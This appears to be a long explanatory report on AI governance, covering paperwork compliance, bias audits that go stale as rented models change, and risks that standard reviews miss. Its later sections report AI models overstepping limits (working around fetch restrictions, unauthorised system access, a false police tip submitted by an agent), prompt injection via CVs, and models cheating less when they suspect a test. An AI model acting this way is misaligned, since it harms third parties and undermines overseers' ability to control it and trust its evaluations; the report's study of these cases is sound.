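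Organisational support is just as scarce. More than 120 studies reported that companies put other AI work ahead of responsible AI, and staff said they had time only for superficial checks. This was worse at start-ups than at large companies. More than 100 studies found the available guidance too general for the task at hand. For example, a hiring team told to "ensure fairness" still doesn't know which groups to compare or what to do about a low ratio. Teams also follow different documentation standards, nobody is sure who should maintain the documents, and the models they describe keep changing.

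The review is limited mainly by the kind of evidence available. Of its 161 studies, 106 used interviews, with 27 participants on average, and 28 used surveys. Researchers watched people at work in three studies, and only two studies included a controlled experiment. The literature therefore offers good evidence of what practitioners believe but poor evidence of whether a model card or an impact assessment prevents harm. The trend towards routine also rests mostly on practitioners' own accounts, and they may simply give better answers now that they know they are supposed to care about fairness.

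Five of the review's nine authors work at Microsoft Research. Microsoft sells AI systems and publishes its own impact assessment template, but the review's findings are not favorable to the industry.

### Staff who thought it did not apply to them

Nahar, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model*, observed ordinary work at a technology organisation whose governance team had produced templates, instructions and training. They chose this method because people who consider responsible AI (RAI) a waste of time rarely volunteer to be interviewed about it. Over eight months in 2023, they spent about 22 hours in 15 meetings and working sessions, and they also interviewed five people.

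Most data scientists ignored the material. One completed only the data sources section of a design template, which she needed for her own task, and skipped the sections on fairness and validation. Another would use the assessment templates only if the organisation made her. Responsible AI came up once in project meetings, in passing. One team completed the templates, but after the work was over, to show clients that it had complied.

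A template that a team fills in after making its design decisions may look exactly like one that shaped the design. An auditor who only checks that every project has a completed template would pass both. If the company keeps the editing history, the auditor could catch the problem by comparing the date of each template with the dates of the decisions it describes.

The researchers studied one organisation, which didn't allow recordings, so they relied on their notes. They heard similar accounts from colleagues elsewhere, but this is weak evidence for a general claim.

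Nahar and colleagues also tested a remedy, using a language model to write short stories in which the kind of system a practitioner works on causes surprising harm. In one, a program that schedules building maintenance keeps delaying repairs to the accessible lift because hardly anyone uses it, until the lift breaks down and traps the one employee who depends on it. In a trial with 29 practitioners, those who read such stories spent about ten times as long identifying possible harms as those who read more ordinary ones, and came up with five times as many new categories of harm.

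The trial was small, and listing more harms does not by itself make a product safer. But the results suggest that some of the indifference comes from abstract questions on the forms, which are easier to fix than a lack of conscience.

### Going round the process

Some companies knowingly skip their own procedures. A survey of senior AI executives, published by EY (2026) in September, found that 47% of AI decision-makers knew their organisation had bypassed its governance processes to deploy AI faster, as Gonzalez (2026) reports in *AI leaders fear rapid tech deployment is encouraging staff to bypass governance*.

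*EY AI Risk & Governance Survey* (Neely, 2026), a short commentary by an independent adviser, describes a survey of 202 senior decision-makers at American public companies worth more than a billion dollars. Of the respondents, 98% worked at a company with a formal AI governance policy. If the survey's percentages refer to the whole sample, at least 45% worked at a company that had a policy and, to their knowledge, had bypassed its own governance. About a quarter said they couldn't detect unauthorised AI agents in their own systems.

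With 202 respondents, the 95% confidence interval around 47% runs from about 40% to 54%. That assumes a random sample, which business surveys rarely have, and the result can't be applied to small firms, public agencies or other countries. The figure also counts a company that skipped one review in three years the same as one that skips them every week. It may also be too low, because executives don't hear about every bypass and some won't report the ones they know about.

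EY sells AI accountability services, which it advertises in *Know Your AI* (2023), so it has a commercial interest in finding a governance gap. The leader of its AI work on technology risk in the Americas co-wrote its article on the survey, *AI governance has entered its next phase* (Jackson and McLain, 2026). This interest doesn't make the 47% figure wrong, since executives gain little by admitting that they broke their own rules, but it is a reason to look for support from other sources.

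Other consultancies' figures support the same conclusion but have the same weakness. An earlier poll by EY (2026) found that 52% of AI projects run by individual departments of technology companies had no formal approval or oversight. In Grant Thornton's *2026 AI Impact Survey Report* (2026), 78% of 950 business leaders lacked strong confidence that they could pass an independent AI governance audit within 90 days. The academic studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed are stronger evidence, because most of the researchers had nothing to sell and they repeatedly heard about the same pressure to launch quickly. Those studies don't give a percentage, so 47% is best read as "common among large American companies".

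### Documents as ceremony

Sociologists described this pattern decades before companies had AI policies. In *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977), John Meyer and Brian Rowan argued that organisations adopt many formal structures because outsiders expect them, whether or not they help with the work. A hospital or company without the expected departments and procedures looks negligent, even if it performs well. When the procedures would get in the way, the organisation keeps them for display and lets staff work as before, which Meyer and Rowan called decoupling. They added that such organisations tend to avoid close inspection because it would expose the difference between the formal procedures and the actual work.

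Lauren Edelman applied the idea to employment law. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 prohibited discrimination but said little about what an employer had to do to comply. Employers responded by creating equal-opportunity offices, written policies and grievance procedures. These showed good faith to outsiders and, Edelman argued in 1992, left managers much of their old freedom. In a 2011 study, she and her colleagues examined about a thousand federal court opinions from 1965 to 1999 and found that judges increasingly accepted such structures as evidence of compliance without asking whether they worked, so employers had in effect helped to write the legal standard that courts applied to them.

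Sociologists call it symbolic compliance when an organisation adopts the visible signs of obeying a rule without changing what the rule was meant to change. AI governance lends itself to this because phrases such as "reasonable care" are as vague as the 1964 act, and companies, consultants and standards bodies are deciding what they mean. Colorado's repealed 2024 act would have given a legal defence to some companies that followed NIST's framework or ISO/IEC 42001. The team that filled in its templates for clients after finishing the work is a clear case of decoupling.

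But the theory is easy to overuse. A company that wants to look respectable may also want its hiring tool to work, and the same impact assessment can serve both purposes. A document written for cynical reasons can still have an effect. To find out whether it does, a researcher would have to check whether it changed any decisions.

### What records are good for

Some evidence in favour of paperwork comes from the same field as Edelman's. In *Best Practices or Best Guesses?* (2006), Alexandra Kalev, Frank Dobbin and Erin Kelly followed 708 American workplaces between 1971 and 2002 to see which diversity programmes were followed by more women and Black men in management. Programmes that made somebody responsible, through a written plan, a committee or a full-time member of staff, had the broadest effect. Training managers and grading them on diversity had the least. Employers chose their own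 programmes, so this wasn't an experiment, but the results suggest that naming an owner for each risk in a register may be worth more than scoring it, provided the owner has enough authority to act.

Records also let outsiders establish later what went wrong. The State Comptroller could show that the city agency enforcing Local Law 144 had ignored its own Enforcement Workbook only because the agency had written one. Similarly, a rejected applicant might sue the employer two years after applying, when the provider has retired the model and the engineers have moved on. An expert might then need a dated note of the model's name, the instructions and the cut-off to work out why the applicant scored 68. The note would be useful even if nobody at the company had read it in the meantime.

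An honest entry in a governance record, such as "applicants with career gaps score lower; not yet fixed", can help an applicant's lawyer build a case against the company. Company lawyers know this and may advise staff to write less, or more vaguely. Courts and regulators could reduce the incentive to do so by treating a missing record as worse than an unflattering one.

Supporters also argue that having to fill in a form makes people look for problems. According to Neely, 92% of the organisations in EY's 2026 survey that put AI deployments through a formal assurance review found problems by doing so, and the reviews changed decisions. This is encouraging, but EY sells such reviews, and the 92% is a share of organisations, not of reviews. If each review had only a 10% chance of finding a problem, an organisation that carried out 24 would have a 92% chance of finding at least one.

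The share of reviews that changed a decision would be more informative. A company can calculate it from its own files by counting the past year's impact assessments, then counting those after which the team moved a cut-off, dropped a use or cancelled the project. It should leave out assessments dated after the launch, because they can't have affected the decision to launch.

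## How an audited system changes after the audit

Even an impact assessment that shaped the decision to launch can go out of date, because the employer or its provider may change the system afterwards. Bias audits can go out of date in the same way, and researchers have started to measure how often rented models change and whether the changes affect an audit's result.

### Three premises and a missing fourth

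The argument that audits suit only stable systems has three premises:

1. An audit describes a system on one date.
2. The organisation relies on the audit for longer.
3. The system changes in between.

If all three hold, then for part of the time the organisation relies on a description of a system it no longer uses.

An employer in New York may rely on a bias audit for up to one year, according to the law firm Fisher Phillips. An audit based on past hiring records may be partly out of date on the day the auditor signs it, because those records can be months old.

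Most language models that companies rent don't learn from the CVs they process. Their weights, the numbers that determine their output, stay the same until somebody changes them. Critics often overstate the third premise. For example, Entrepreneur's *The AI Governance Mistake Many Companies Don’t Realize They’re Making*, an opinion piece for executives, likens an audit to a photograph and AI systems to living organisms that keep evolving with the data they encounter, which isn't true of these models. Its list of causes of change is more accurate: vendors update models, customers' behaviour shifts, and departments find new uses for a tool.

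Changes to a system after an audit make the audit misleading only if they alter what it measured. *Auditing a Moving Target* (Facchini, 2026) uses the term "temporal validity" for how long an audit's findings still match the model's actual output. For a hiring tool, the findings have to match the output of the whole system, including the cut-off. Relying on an audit for one year does no harm if its temporal validity is three years, but if it is three weeks, applicants will find an outdated result on the employer's careers page for most of the year.

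### Applicants, instructions and uses

The hiring tool in the running case can change in five ways.

| What changes | Example | Who causes it | How the employer can find out |
|---|---|---|---|
| People and data | More applicants have career gaps | Applicants and the job market | From its own hiring records |
| Instructions and cut-offs | The cut-off rises from 70 to 80 | The employer's engineers | By asking the engineers |
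| Version drift | A new safety filter around the same model | The provider | Often only by testing |
| Product drift | The provider replaces or retires the model | The provider | From a notice or release notes |
| New uses | Managers use the scores for promotions | The employer's managers | Only if the managers report it |

An impact ratio can change because the applicants change, even if the tool stays the same. Suppose the tool advances 60% of applicants with unbroken careers and 20% of those with a long gap. In January, 10% of the men and 20% of the women have a gap, so the tool advances 56% of the men and 52% of the women, a ratio of 0.93. In June, the employer advertises to parents returning to work, and half of the women who apply have a gap. The tool now advances 40% of the women, and if the men's figures stay the same, the ratio falls to 0.71.

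*Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) gives shifting data as one reason testing before launch is not enough. It adds that people also adjust to a system's outputs. For example, job applicants might learn from each other which phrases score well, and those with friends at the company would probably learn first.

This part of the problem predates AI, because the people who took an employer's written exam also varied from year to year. But when an employer rents a model, the company that supplies it can also change the test itself without telling the employer.

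The employer can also change the result by editing the instructions. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) tested language models that had been told not to discriminate, using CVs that differed only in signs of the candidate's race or sex. The models showed almost no bias in a simple test. Adding details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page, raised one model's gap in interview rates between Black and White candidates from 2 to 11 percentage points.

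The effects were hard to predict. Three leading commercial models of the time developed gaps of 6 to 9 points when the instructions described Meta's culture and required a yes or no answer. The gap disappeared when the researchers asked for reasoning before the answer, and came back when they added an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Across all the tests, the gaps reached 12 points and always favoured Black candidates over White ones and women over men. An engineer could quickly add a paragraph about company culture after the audit without thinking to tell the auditor.

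In a more recent study, *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) sent 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and medical triage to five newer models. None of their 36 planned comparisons between demographic groups showed a statistically reliable difference after they corrected for the number of tests. Rewording the instructions made no difference either. Both studies may be right, since Vohra and Ravikiran paraphrased an instruction, while Karvonen and Marks gave the model new information about the employer and how selective it was.

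Vohra and Ravikiran also found that comparing two audits can be misleading if they cover different applications. Their reworded instructions at first seemed to lower the ratings of Black applicants by 0.32 points on a five-point scale, but the Black and White names had been attached to different applications in that part of the experiment. When the researchers compared like with like, the effect shrank to 0.01. Two yearly audits of a real hiring tool also cover different applicants, so comparing them can be misleading in the same way.

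The simplest change is a new use. If managers start using a hiring tool's scores for promotions, the audit covers only outside applicants, not current employees. Some new uses also cause harms that ratios don't measure.

### Changes the provider makes

Facchini divides providers' changes into two kinds. In version drift, the model stays the same but the provider serves it differently, for example with new hardware, safety filters or default settings. In product drift, the provider replaces, redirects or retires the model offered under a given name.

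Providers acknowledge both version drift and product drift. OpenAI's documentation says that changes to its infrastructure, made a few times a year, can alter the output of an unchanged model. In July 2026, Anthropic put its model Fable 5 back into service with the same weights and a new safety filter. Both changes are version drift. Google's release notes of 8 October 2026 said that requests for gemini-3.7-flash now went to gemini-3.8-flash, so a customer could keep using the old name and get the new model, which is a clear case of product drift.

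*Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) reports that the name deepseek-chat covered ten releases in 19 months. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) points out that a company normally tests a new version of a software component before deciding whether to adopt it, whereas a rented model can change without the company doing anything.

A provider can withdraw a model from some customers while others keep using it. In January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would remove GPT-4.1 from ChatGPT about two weeks later but make no change to its API, which developers use to call the model from their own software (OpenAI, 2026). A recruiter who pasted CVs into ChatGPT therefore lost the model in February, while an employer whose engineers had connected it to a database through the API could keep it for almost another year.

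To find out how often such changes happen, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, sent the single letter "x" every hour to 189 endpoints, each being one model as served by one company. They recorded the probabilities the model gave to possible next words or word fragments. These probabilities vary slightly from one request to the next, so the researchers reported a change only when the averages moved far outside their usual range.

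Over more than four months, the researchers found 37 suspected changes, a rate of 0.86 per endpoint per year. The rate ranged from 2.2 a year at the hosting company Fireworks AI to zero at OpenAI. They asked some of the companies about earlier suspected changes. Two hosts, Lambda and Nebius AI, declined to give details, though Nebius said it makes changes regularly.

This is the best available estimate of how often endpoints change, but it doesn't show how often a change makes an audit out of date. The method doesn't distinguish a new model from new hardware, and one of the changes was probably a superficial change in how the host turned the model's output into text. The threshold was strict, so the researchers may have missed smaller changes. The method also works only on endpoints that reveal the probabilities, which made up 23% of those that responded on OpenRouter, a large gateway to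 language models.

An outsider without such a method has little evidence to rely on. Abraham and Bucknall examined nine providers and found that seven published safety measurements, but none let an outsider verify that the model it serves is the one it tested. The terms of service of six providers restricted, or could be read as restricting, independent testing. One person scored the providers, and a co-author then checked the evidence for the scores.

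### The same audit, 13 months apart

Facchini, of the Technical University of Munich, repeated a whole audit. Acting as a venture capitalist, each model read the same short pitch for an AI language-learning tool, decided whether to invest and, if so, named an amount in euros. Only the founder's name and university varied. The 36 names signalled two sexes and six origins. Of the six universities, three were elite (Harvard, Oxford and Tsinghua) and three were less famous institutions in the same countries. These combinations gave 216 founders, and each model saw every one 25 times.

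The first round, in September 2025, covered four models. By September 2026, Google and Mistral had retired theirs, and Together AI had removed the DeepSeek model from the service Facchini used, although others could still run it. Facchini could still access only OpenAI's GPT-4.1 under the same name, which includes a date and is supposed to identify a fixed version. Facchini tested it again, along with the other providers' newer models, and ran a third round in October with five extra pitches. The three rounds totaled 248,400 requests.

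GPT-4.1 favoured founders from elite universities in both 2025 and 2026, but by less in 2026. On an average investment of roughly €120,000, it gave elite founders about €17,000 more than others in 2025 and €13,000 more in 2026. The effect fell from 0.47 to 0.37 in Cohen's d, which is the difference between the two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individual amounts vary. If the amounts followed a bell curve, a randomly chosen elite founder would have received more than a randomly chosen non-elite one about 63% of the time in 2025 and 60% in 2026.

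That fall may be due to chance. It is statistically significant if each of the thousands of requests counts as a separate observation, but not on a stricter test that counts each of the 36 names as one observation. The stricter test is better for judging whether a result would hold for other founders. The evidence of change comes from testing nine effects together: university, sex, five of the origins and two of the countries. If nothing had changed, differences as large as those between the two years would occur about once in 200 tries (p = 0.005). The largest change was in a preference for French names over White American ones, which fell from 0.30 to zero, but no single effect changed reliably on the stricter test.

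An auditor who had published all nine figures in 2025 would have been wrong about the pattern a year later, and could not have said with confidence which figure was wrong. The instructions can't explain the difference, because the instruction files from the two years are identical. But the 2025 responses don't record which version of the model produced them, so Facchini can't tell whether OpenAI changed how it served the same model or offered a different model under the same name.

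### A bias that moved

The clearest change was between two DeepSeek models. The 2025 model funded elite founders about 7 percentage points more often than others and gave those it funded €30,435 more. In its successor, the gap in funding rates grew to 33 points, but the gap in amounts fell to €9,403.

An auditor who looked only at the amounts for funded founders would have reported that the bias had fallen by about two thirds. If the auditor had instead counted rejected founders as receiving nothing, the gap would have more than doubled, from about €31,000 to €75,000.

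New York's formula would have shown this change. Based on the published rates, the older model funded about 62% of founders from elite universities and 56% of the others, an impact ratio of 0.89. Its successor funded about 91% and 57%, a ratio of 0.63. New York's audits don't cover the university a person attended, but if the four-fifths rule were applied to these ratios, the older model would pass the 0.8 threshold and its successor would fail.

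The same formula would not have detected the change in GPT-4.1, which funded every founder in both years and so had a funding impact ratio of exactly 1 each time. An audit that reported only that ratio would still have been accurate in 2026. How long an audit stays accurate therefore depends on what the auditor measured as well as on what the provider did.

All four successors differed from the models they replaced when Facchini tested the nine effects together. But the Google, DeepSeek and Mistral measurements were taken a year apart, so other changes during that year could also have contributed to the differences. Facchini tested only the OpenAI pair on the same day. The OpenAI successor's elite gap was almost twice as large as its predecessor's, about €25,000 against €13,000, but the difference was not statistically significant after correction for the number of tests.

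From one Mistral model to its successor, the elite effect fell slightly in euros, from about €24,000 to €20,000, but rose from 0.23 to 0.51 in Cohen's d. Cohen's d measures the gap in standard deviations, and the successor's amounts varied far less than its predecessor's. A regulator who read only the Cohen's d figures would have thought the bias had doubled.

### How much warning providers give

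Facchini also read the public documents and contracts of the five providers and Together AI, and compared the notice they promise before retiring a model with the notice they gave.

| Company | Notice promised for standard models | What happened to the model in the study |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 6 months | GPT-4.1: 3 months |
| Mistral | 6 months | Mistral Large 2411: 3 months |
| Anthropic | 60 days | Claude Fable 5.1: still in service |
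| Together AI (host of DeepSeek) | 2 to 3 weeks | DeepSeek-V3.1: the documents give only a removal date |
| Google | None | Gemini 2.0 Flash: about 3.5 months |

In the two cases where promised and actual notice could be compared, the company gave half the notice it had promised. OpenAI announced on 14 October 2026 that GPT-4.1 would shut down on 14 January 2027. Its policy allows shorter notice for safety or compliance reasons, but OpenAI gave no reason in this case.

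Two cases don't establish that providers usually break their promises. The same OpenAI page shows that customers of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 got the full six months' notice, which for GPT-5 ran from 11 June to 11 December 2026. But none of the contracts that Facchini read guarantees a stable model or a fixed notice period before a model is retired. The promises are in documentation, which the company can edit at any time.

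An employer needs enough notice to test the replacement system. Three months is probably enough, but two weeks would be difficult. If the provider announces a redirect only in its release notes, an employer that doesn't read them gets no notice. Facchini emphasizes that no notice period covers a full year, but that seems the wrong comparison, because an employer doesn't need a year's warning that its audit will expire.

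### What stayed the same

The 2025 audit's broad finding, that language models tend to favour founders from elite universities, still held in 2026 for models that didn't exist when the audit took place. The models showed this preference in all 16 runs, across five providers and 13 months. They also favoured women in all 16. In the third round, which tested six models on six different pitches, the elite preference was statistically reliable in 33 of the 36 combinations, and all three exceptions came from one OpenAI model.

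Facchini explains this with a theory of "evidence anchoring". Some biases occur in a single model, but others occur across a whole class of models because developers train them on similar data in similar ways. When a provider replaces one model with another, a shared bias persists, but the audit's figures describe only the old model. An employer whose provider controls the model can therefore be accountable for a real bias that the figures no longer measure.

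*Monocultural Biases* (2026) also supports the idea of shared biases. It compared models before and after post-training, the later stage of training that shapes how a model responds to requests, and found that post-training made their demographic biases more alike. If providers' methods keep converging, a finding about one model should become a better guide to the next model.

The direction of a bias can reverse in later models. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) asked 14 models to screen pairs of applicants for real job advertisements. The applicants in each pair were identical except for their names, which suggested a Black or a White applicant. The oldest model, OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo from 2023, approved White-sounding names more often, by 2.1 percentage points. The models from 2024 onwards either showed no reliable difference or favoured Black-sounding names, by up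 to 3 points. Preferences between men and women reversed in much the same way.

If an employer audited a tool built on GPT-3.5-turbo and then switched to GPT-4o mini, the audit would have reported a gap in the opposite direction from the new model's. The gaps are small, though. If a tool approved about half of all applicants, a gap of 2 or 3 percentage points would give an impact ratio of about 0.95, which passes the four-fifths rule whichever group is favored. The sample also includes only one model from 2023, so the reversal could partly reflect that model's peculiarities. The models in Facchini's study all date from November 2024 or later, so the study couldn't have detected an earlier shift.

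### How much of the change could be noise

To tell whether a model has changed over a year, a researcher needs to know how much its results vary when nothing has changed. Facchini could not estimate that variation properly, because each model had only one repeat on the original pitch, five weeks after the second round.

In the repeat, GPT-4.1's elite effect was 0.38, almost the same as the 0.37 measured five weeks earlier, and none of the nine effects had reliably changed. But the elite effect in Claude Fable 5.1 rose from 0.71 to 0.88 in those five weeks, and the gap in euros nearly doubled, although the model's name and Facchini's settings had stayed the same. In one of OpenAI's newer models the effect halved, from 0.34 to 0.17, though this change was not reliable on the stricter test.

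Either the providers changed something in those five weeks or the measurements vary more than the statistics suggest. Both possibilities are a problem for an annual audit, because its figure would soon be out of date or was never as precise as it looked. The two explanations call for different responses, but the study's results don't show which is correct.

Facchini also formed the theory after seeing the results of the first two rounds, as the paper states. The conclusion that audits expire therefore fits the data, but it was not predicted in advance. Facchini did predict the direction of the elite effect in the third round. The study covers one hypothetical task, nobody checked how people perceive the 36 names, and one person coded the providers' documents with help from a language model. Hiring tools may change more or less than these investment decisions did.

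### How long an annual audit lasts: an illustration

A simple calculation shows what different rates of change would mean. It is an illustration, not an estimate for any real tool. Suppose that changes arrive at random, at an average rate of r a year, and that each one makes the audit out of date. The chance that no change has happened by time t, measured in years, is e^(−rt). Averaging this over the year after the audit gives the share of the year for which the audit, on average, describes the system in use:

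share of the year = (1 − e^(−r)) ÷ r

| Changes a year (r) | Average share of the year covered | Chance that the audit lasts all year |
|---|---|---|
| 0.86 (average found by Chauvin and colleagues) | 67% | 42% |
| 1 | 63% | 37% |
| 2.2 (the rate at Fireworks AI) | 40% | 11% |
| 4 | 25% | 2% |
| 12 | 8% | Less than 0.001% |

The rate has to include the employer's own changes. If the provider changes the model once a year and the engineers edit the instructions three times a year, r is 4, and the system stays as it was audited for about three months on average.

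The calculation's weak point is its assumption that every change matters. A provider may move a model to faster hardware without altering any decisions. In laboratory tests, the method that Chauvin and colleagues used could detect one step of additional training, which would probably not change who gets an interview. If a new version added five points to everybody's score, the ranking would stay the same, and so would New York's scoring rates, which depend only on who is above the median. But more people would score above the employer's fixed cut-off of 70, so the ratio at that cut-off could still change.

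The formula can allow for this if r counts only the changes that matter. If one change in ten moves the impact ratio enough to concern a regulator, a system that changes 12 times a year has a relevant rate of 1.2, and its audit holds for 58% of the year on average instead of 8%. With four changes a year, the audit holds for 82%. The strength of the whole argument depends on this fraction, which nobody has measured for hiring tools. Chauvin and colleagues counted changes but did not measure bias, and Facchini, who measured bias on three dates, could not count the changes in between.

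### Where the argument is weak

An employer can avoid both kinds of drift by running a model on its own computers. Some developers publish their models' weights, and an employer that downloads a copy decides when to replace it. Facchini accepts that an ordinary audit works in this case. The employer needs to host the model itself, since 34 of the 37 changes that Chauvin and colleagues detected affected models with published weights that other companies were hosting. Applicants and instructions can still change, but the employer has records of both.

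Pinned versions, which carry a date or number and are meant to stay fixed, offer some of the same protection. Chauvin and colleagues monitored 19 OpenAI endpoints for a combined total of almost seven years and detected no changes. They would have expected about six at the average rate in their data, so OpenAI's models seem to have been steadier than most. But the GPT-4.1 that Facchini audited was also a pinned version, and its pattern of effects still changed. That change could have come after Chauvin and colleagues published in December 2025, so the two findings are compatible.

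A pinned model version eventually shuts down, but it may last long enough for an employer to get a full year from an annual audit. GPT-4.1 came out in April 2025 and shuts down in January 2027, 21 months later. An employer that built its tool in the first few months could have relied on one annual audit for its full year before having to move to another model. OpenAI also says some developers may be able to pay for dedicated capacity and keep a model after its shutdown date.

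The argument is weakest for tools that hardly change. Some hiring software uses no language model. It might apply a scoring model that the vendor fitted to past applications and updates every year or two. An annual audit suits such a tool reasonably well, provided the applicants don't change much. The published audits rarely identify the version, so it is unknown how many of the tools in New York are like this.

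## Risks that the standard reviews do not ask about

An employer whose hiring tool never changes can keep using last January's audit, but only for the question the auditor asked. That question was chosen with earlier software in mind. New York's lawmakers, for example, were thinking of programs that rank or score applicants, not programs that send email.

How much this matters depends on the kind of review. A bias audit covers only a set list of harms, because the city's rule specifies both the groups and the calculation. An impact assessment usually leaves space for other risks, and members of a review board can ask anything, so what these reviews cover depends on which risks people think of. The practitioners who listed five times as many new kinds of harm after reading surprising stories could presumably have imagined those harms beforehand.

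A reviewer who thinks of a new harm may still have no standard to measure it against. Vadlamani and colleagues point out that regulators have defined fairness in testable terms, such as the four-fifths rule, while much safety research assumes that people know unsafe behaviour when they see it. An auditor can't apply the second standard until somebody has seen the behaviour.

### What an agent can do

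In an AI agent, a language model takes an action, such as opening a web page or running a command, then reads the result and chooses its next step. Suppose the employer in the running example turns its screening tool into an agent. Engineers give it a login to the applicant database, an email account and a web browser, and tell it to fill 40 interview slots by Friday.

| What the agent can do | Usual review question | Question that may be missing |
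|---|---|---|
| Use a database login | Does the company store personal data securely? | What could the agent change or delete with this login? |
| Act on outside websites | Does the tool treat applicants fairly? | Which people outside the company could it affect, and how would they complain? |
| Read text written by strangers | Do the training data represent the applicants? | Could a CV contain instructions that the agent follows? |
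| Chain many steps | How accurate is the output? | Which permitted steps are dangerous in combination? |
| Continue when something blocks it | Who can override a decision? | When must the agent stop and ask? |

The fourth row is the hardest to review. Reading CVs, opening applicants' files and sending email are each reasonable permissions for a recruiting agent. But an agent with all three could follow an instruction that a stranger has hidden in a CV and email him other people's files. A reviewer who approves permissions one at a time would miss this, and checking combinations takes much longer because ten permissions make 45 pairs and 120 groups of three.

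Small error rates also compound over many steps. If each step goes right 99% of the time and errors are independent, a 40-step task has only a 67% chance of finishing without an error. A recruiter might notice a wrong score from a scoring tool, but an agent may act on its mistake before anyone looks.

### The false police tip

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four kinds of unintended action by the company's Claude models. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server. It submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have. It worked around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee. It also used link-shortening services to get past limits on its own page-fetching tool.

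Some cases involved websites of US federal, state or local government agencies. Anthropic briefed the White House and notified each agency. It said the cases it had found so far had "minimal real-world impact". It withheld the organisations' names, partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems.

One of the organisations was the Philadelphia Police Department. On 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing example tasks and carrying them out on randomly chosen web pages, one of which was a police site about unsolved murders. According to ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026), the model filled in the tip form, writing that it might have information and recalled seeing someone who matched the description near the street named on the page. Anthropic had told the model not to open or sign in to accounts, buy anything, give out personal details or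 send anything that could do damage, but the instructions did not rule out submitting forms.

The police website's records show the tip marked as spam, and nobody forwarded it to homicide investigators. Anthropic discovered the incident after 72 days, on 28 September, and told the police nine days later, on 7 October, so most of the delay was in detection. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

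According to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), Anthropic said most of the behaviours in its report were "persistence", in which Claude works around a restriction instead of stopping. The company said it was changing its training to make these behaviours less likely. It also cut off live web access for internal evaluations, according to *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026). The false tip doesn't look much like persistence, since the model had made up a task and completed it, and nothing in the published account had blocked it.

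### Would a standard review have caught it?

Anthropic's published account doesn't say which internal reviews this task went through, if any, so the answer is a matter of judgement.

A bias audit would not have caught it, because the task had no applicants and no groups to compare. An impact assessment probably wouldn't have either, because companies mostly write these for products and this was internal work. Even if the team had filled one in, when asked who might be affected they would probably have thought of Claude's users before they thought of murder investigators in Philadelphia.

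A review board had a better chance of catching this, since one member asking what the model would do if it came across a form might have been enough. But a board that reviews only products about to launch would not have seen this task. Medical research committees are closer to what was needed, because they review a study before it begins and ask about the people it could harm.

An ordinary computer-security check is the review most likely to have prevented the false tip, but none of the three standard tools includes one. Security staff routinely ask what an account needs to do and remove every other permission. If the browser had been able to read pages but not submit anything, the tip could not have been sent, whatever the model wrote.

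Someone at Anthropic had evidently thought about the danger, because the instructions banned several kinds of harmful action, but the list was short and did not cover the tip. A list of permitted actions would have been safer, because anything its writer forgot would have been off limits. It would also have made the model less useful for exploring what people do on web pages, which seems to have been the point of the task.

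An earlier Anthropic risk report, on Claude Mythos Preview, had already described the general problem, warning that that model and Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes took concerning actions to get around obstacles. Even when a document identifies a risk correctly, people may not apply the warning to a different model doing a different job.

Finding such incidents afterwards is also difficult. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four more serious cases, in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. An outside partner had built the tests and told the models they had no internet access, but a configuration error gave them access. Anthropic's first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, found three of the incidents. The fourth was in transcripts that this search had missed. The company then scanned roughly 481 million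 transcripts, used Claude to review the 9.2 million that looked relevant, and found nothing else as severe. This work depended on Anthropic having kept the transcripts, and it required software to search them because no committee could read that many.

### When a model suspects a test

Testing a model before release can reveal new risks only if the model behaves in the test as it will in use. Vadlamani and colleagues mention the Volkswagen scandal, in which engineers programmed cars to run more cleanly during emissions tests than on the road. A language model may learn to behave differently in tests without anyone planning it, because tests have recognisable features, such as a temptation placed too conveniently or a company that doesn't exist.

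Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, found signs that Llama-3.3-70B, a model whose internal workings outsiders can inspect, distinguishes tests from real use. A simple statistical classifier could separate test prompts from real ones using only the model's internal activity.

Newer models often write down their suspicion that they are being tested. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tested a version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release. In 96% of cases, the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as its developers intend. The figure comes from AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), which argues that several properties that make it possible to monitor AI systems are weakening.

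The 96% figure is how often the model raised the possibility that it was being tested, not how often it misbehaved. Interpreting it also requires the rate in real use. If the model raised that possibility in 5% of real tasks, its suspicion would be a good guide to when it was being tested. If the rate were 90%, its suspicion would barely distinguish tests from real tasks, and the test might represent its ordinary behaviour quite well.

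Researchers disagree about how a model's suspicion that it is being tested affects its behaviour. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave two models a task with an obvious way to cheat. Adding a line saying the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour cut how often Claude Fable 5.2 cheated from 34% to 7%. The previous version's rate barely changed, from 57% to 53%. The experiment took a couple of days and the comparison used one environment, so peralice calls the result very tentative. If it holds more widely, a test that the model recognises would understate how often it cheats by a factor of about five.

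Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, found a gap in the opposite direction, with all six models they studied making safe choices less often in tests than in comparable real work. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for did, and the effect depended on whether that information was correct. This may be compatible with peralice's result, because the line peralice added also hinted at what the benchmark measured.

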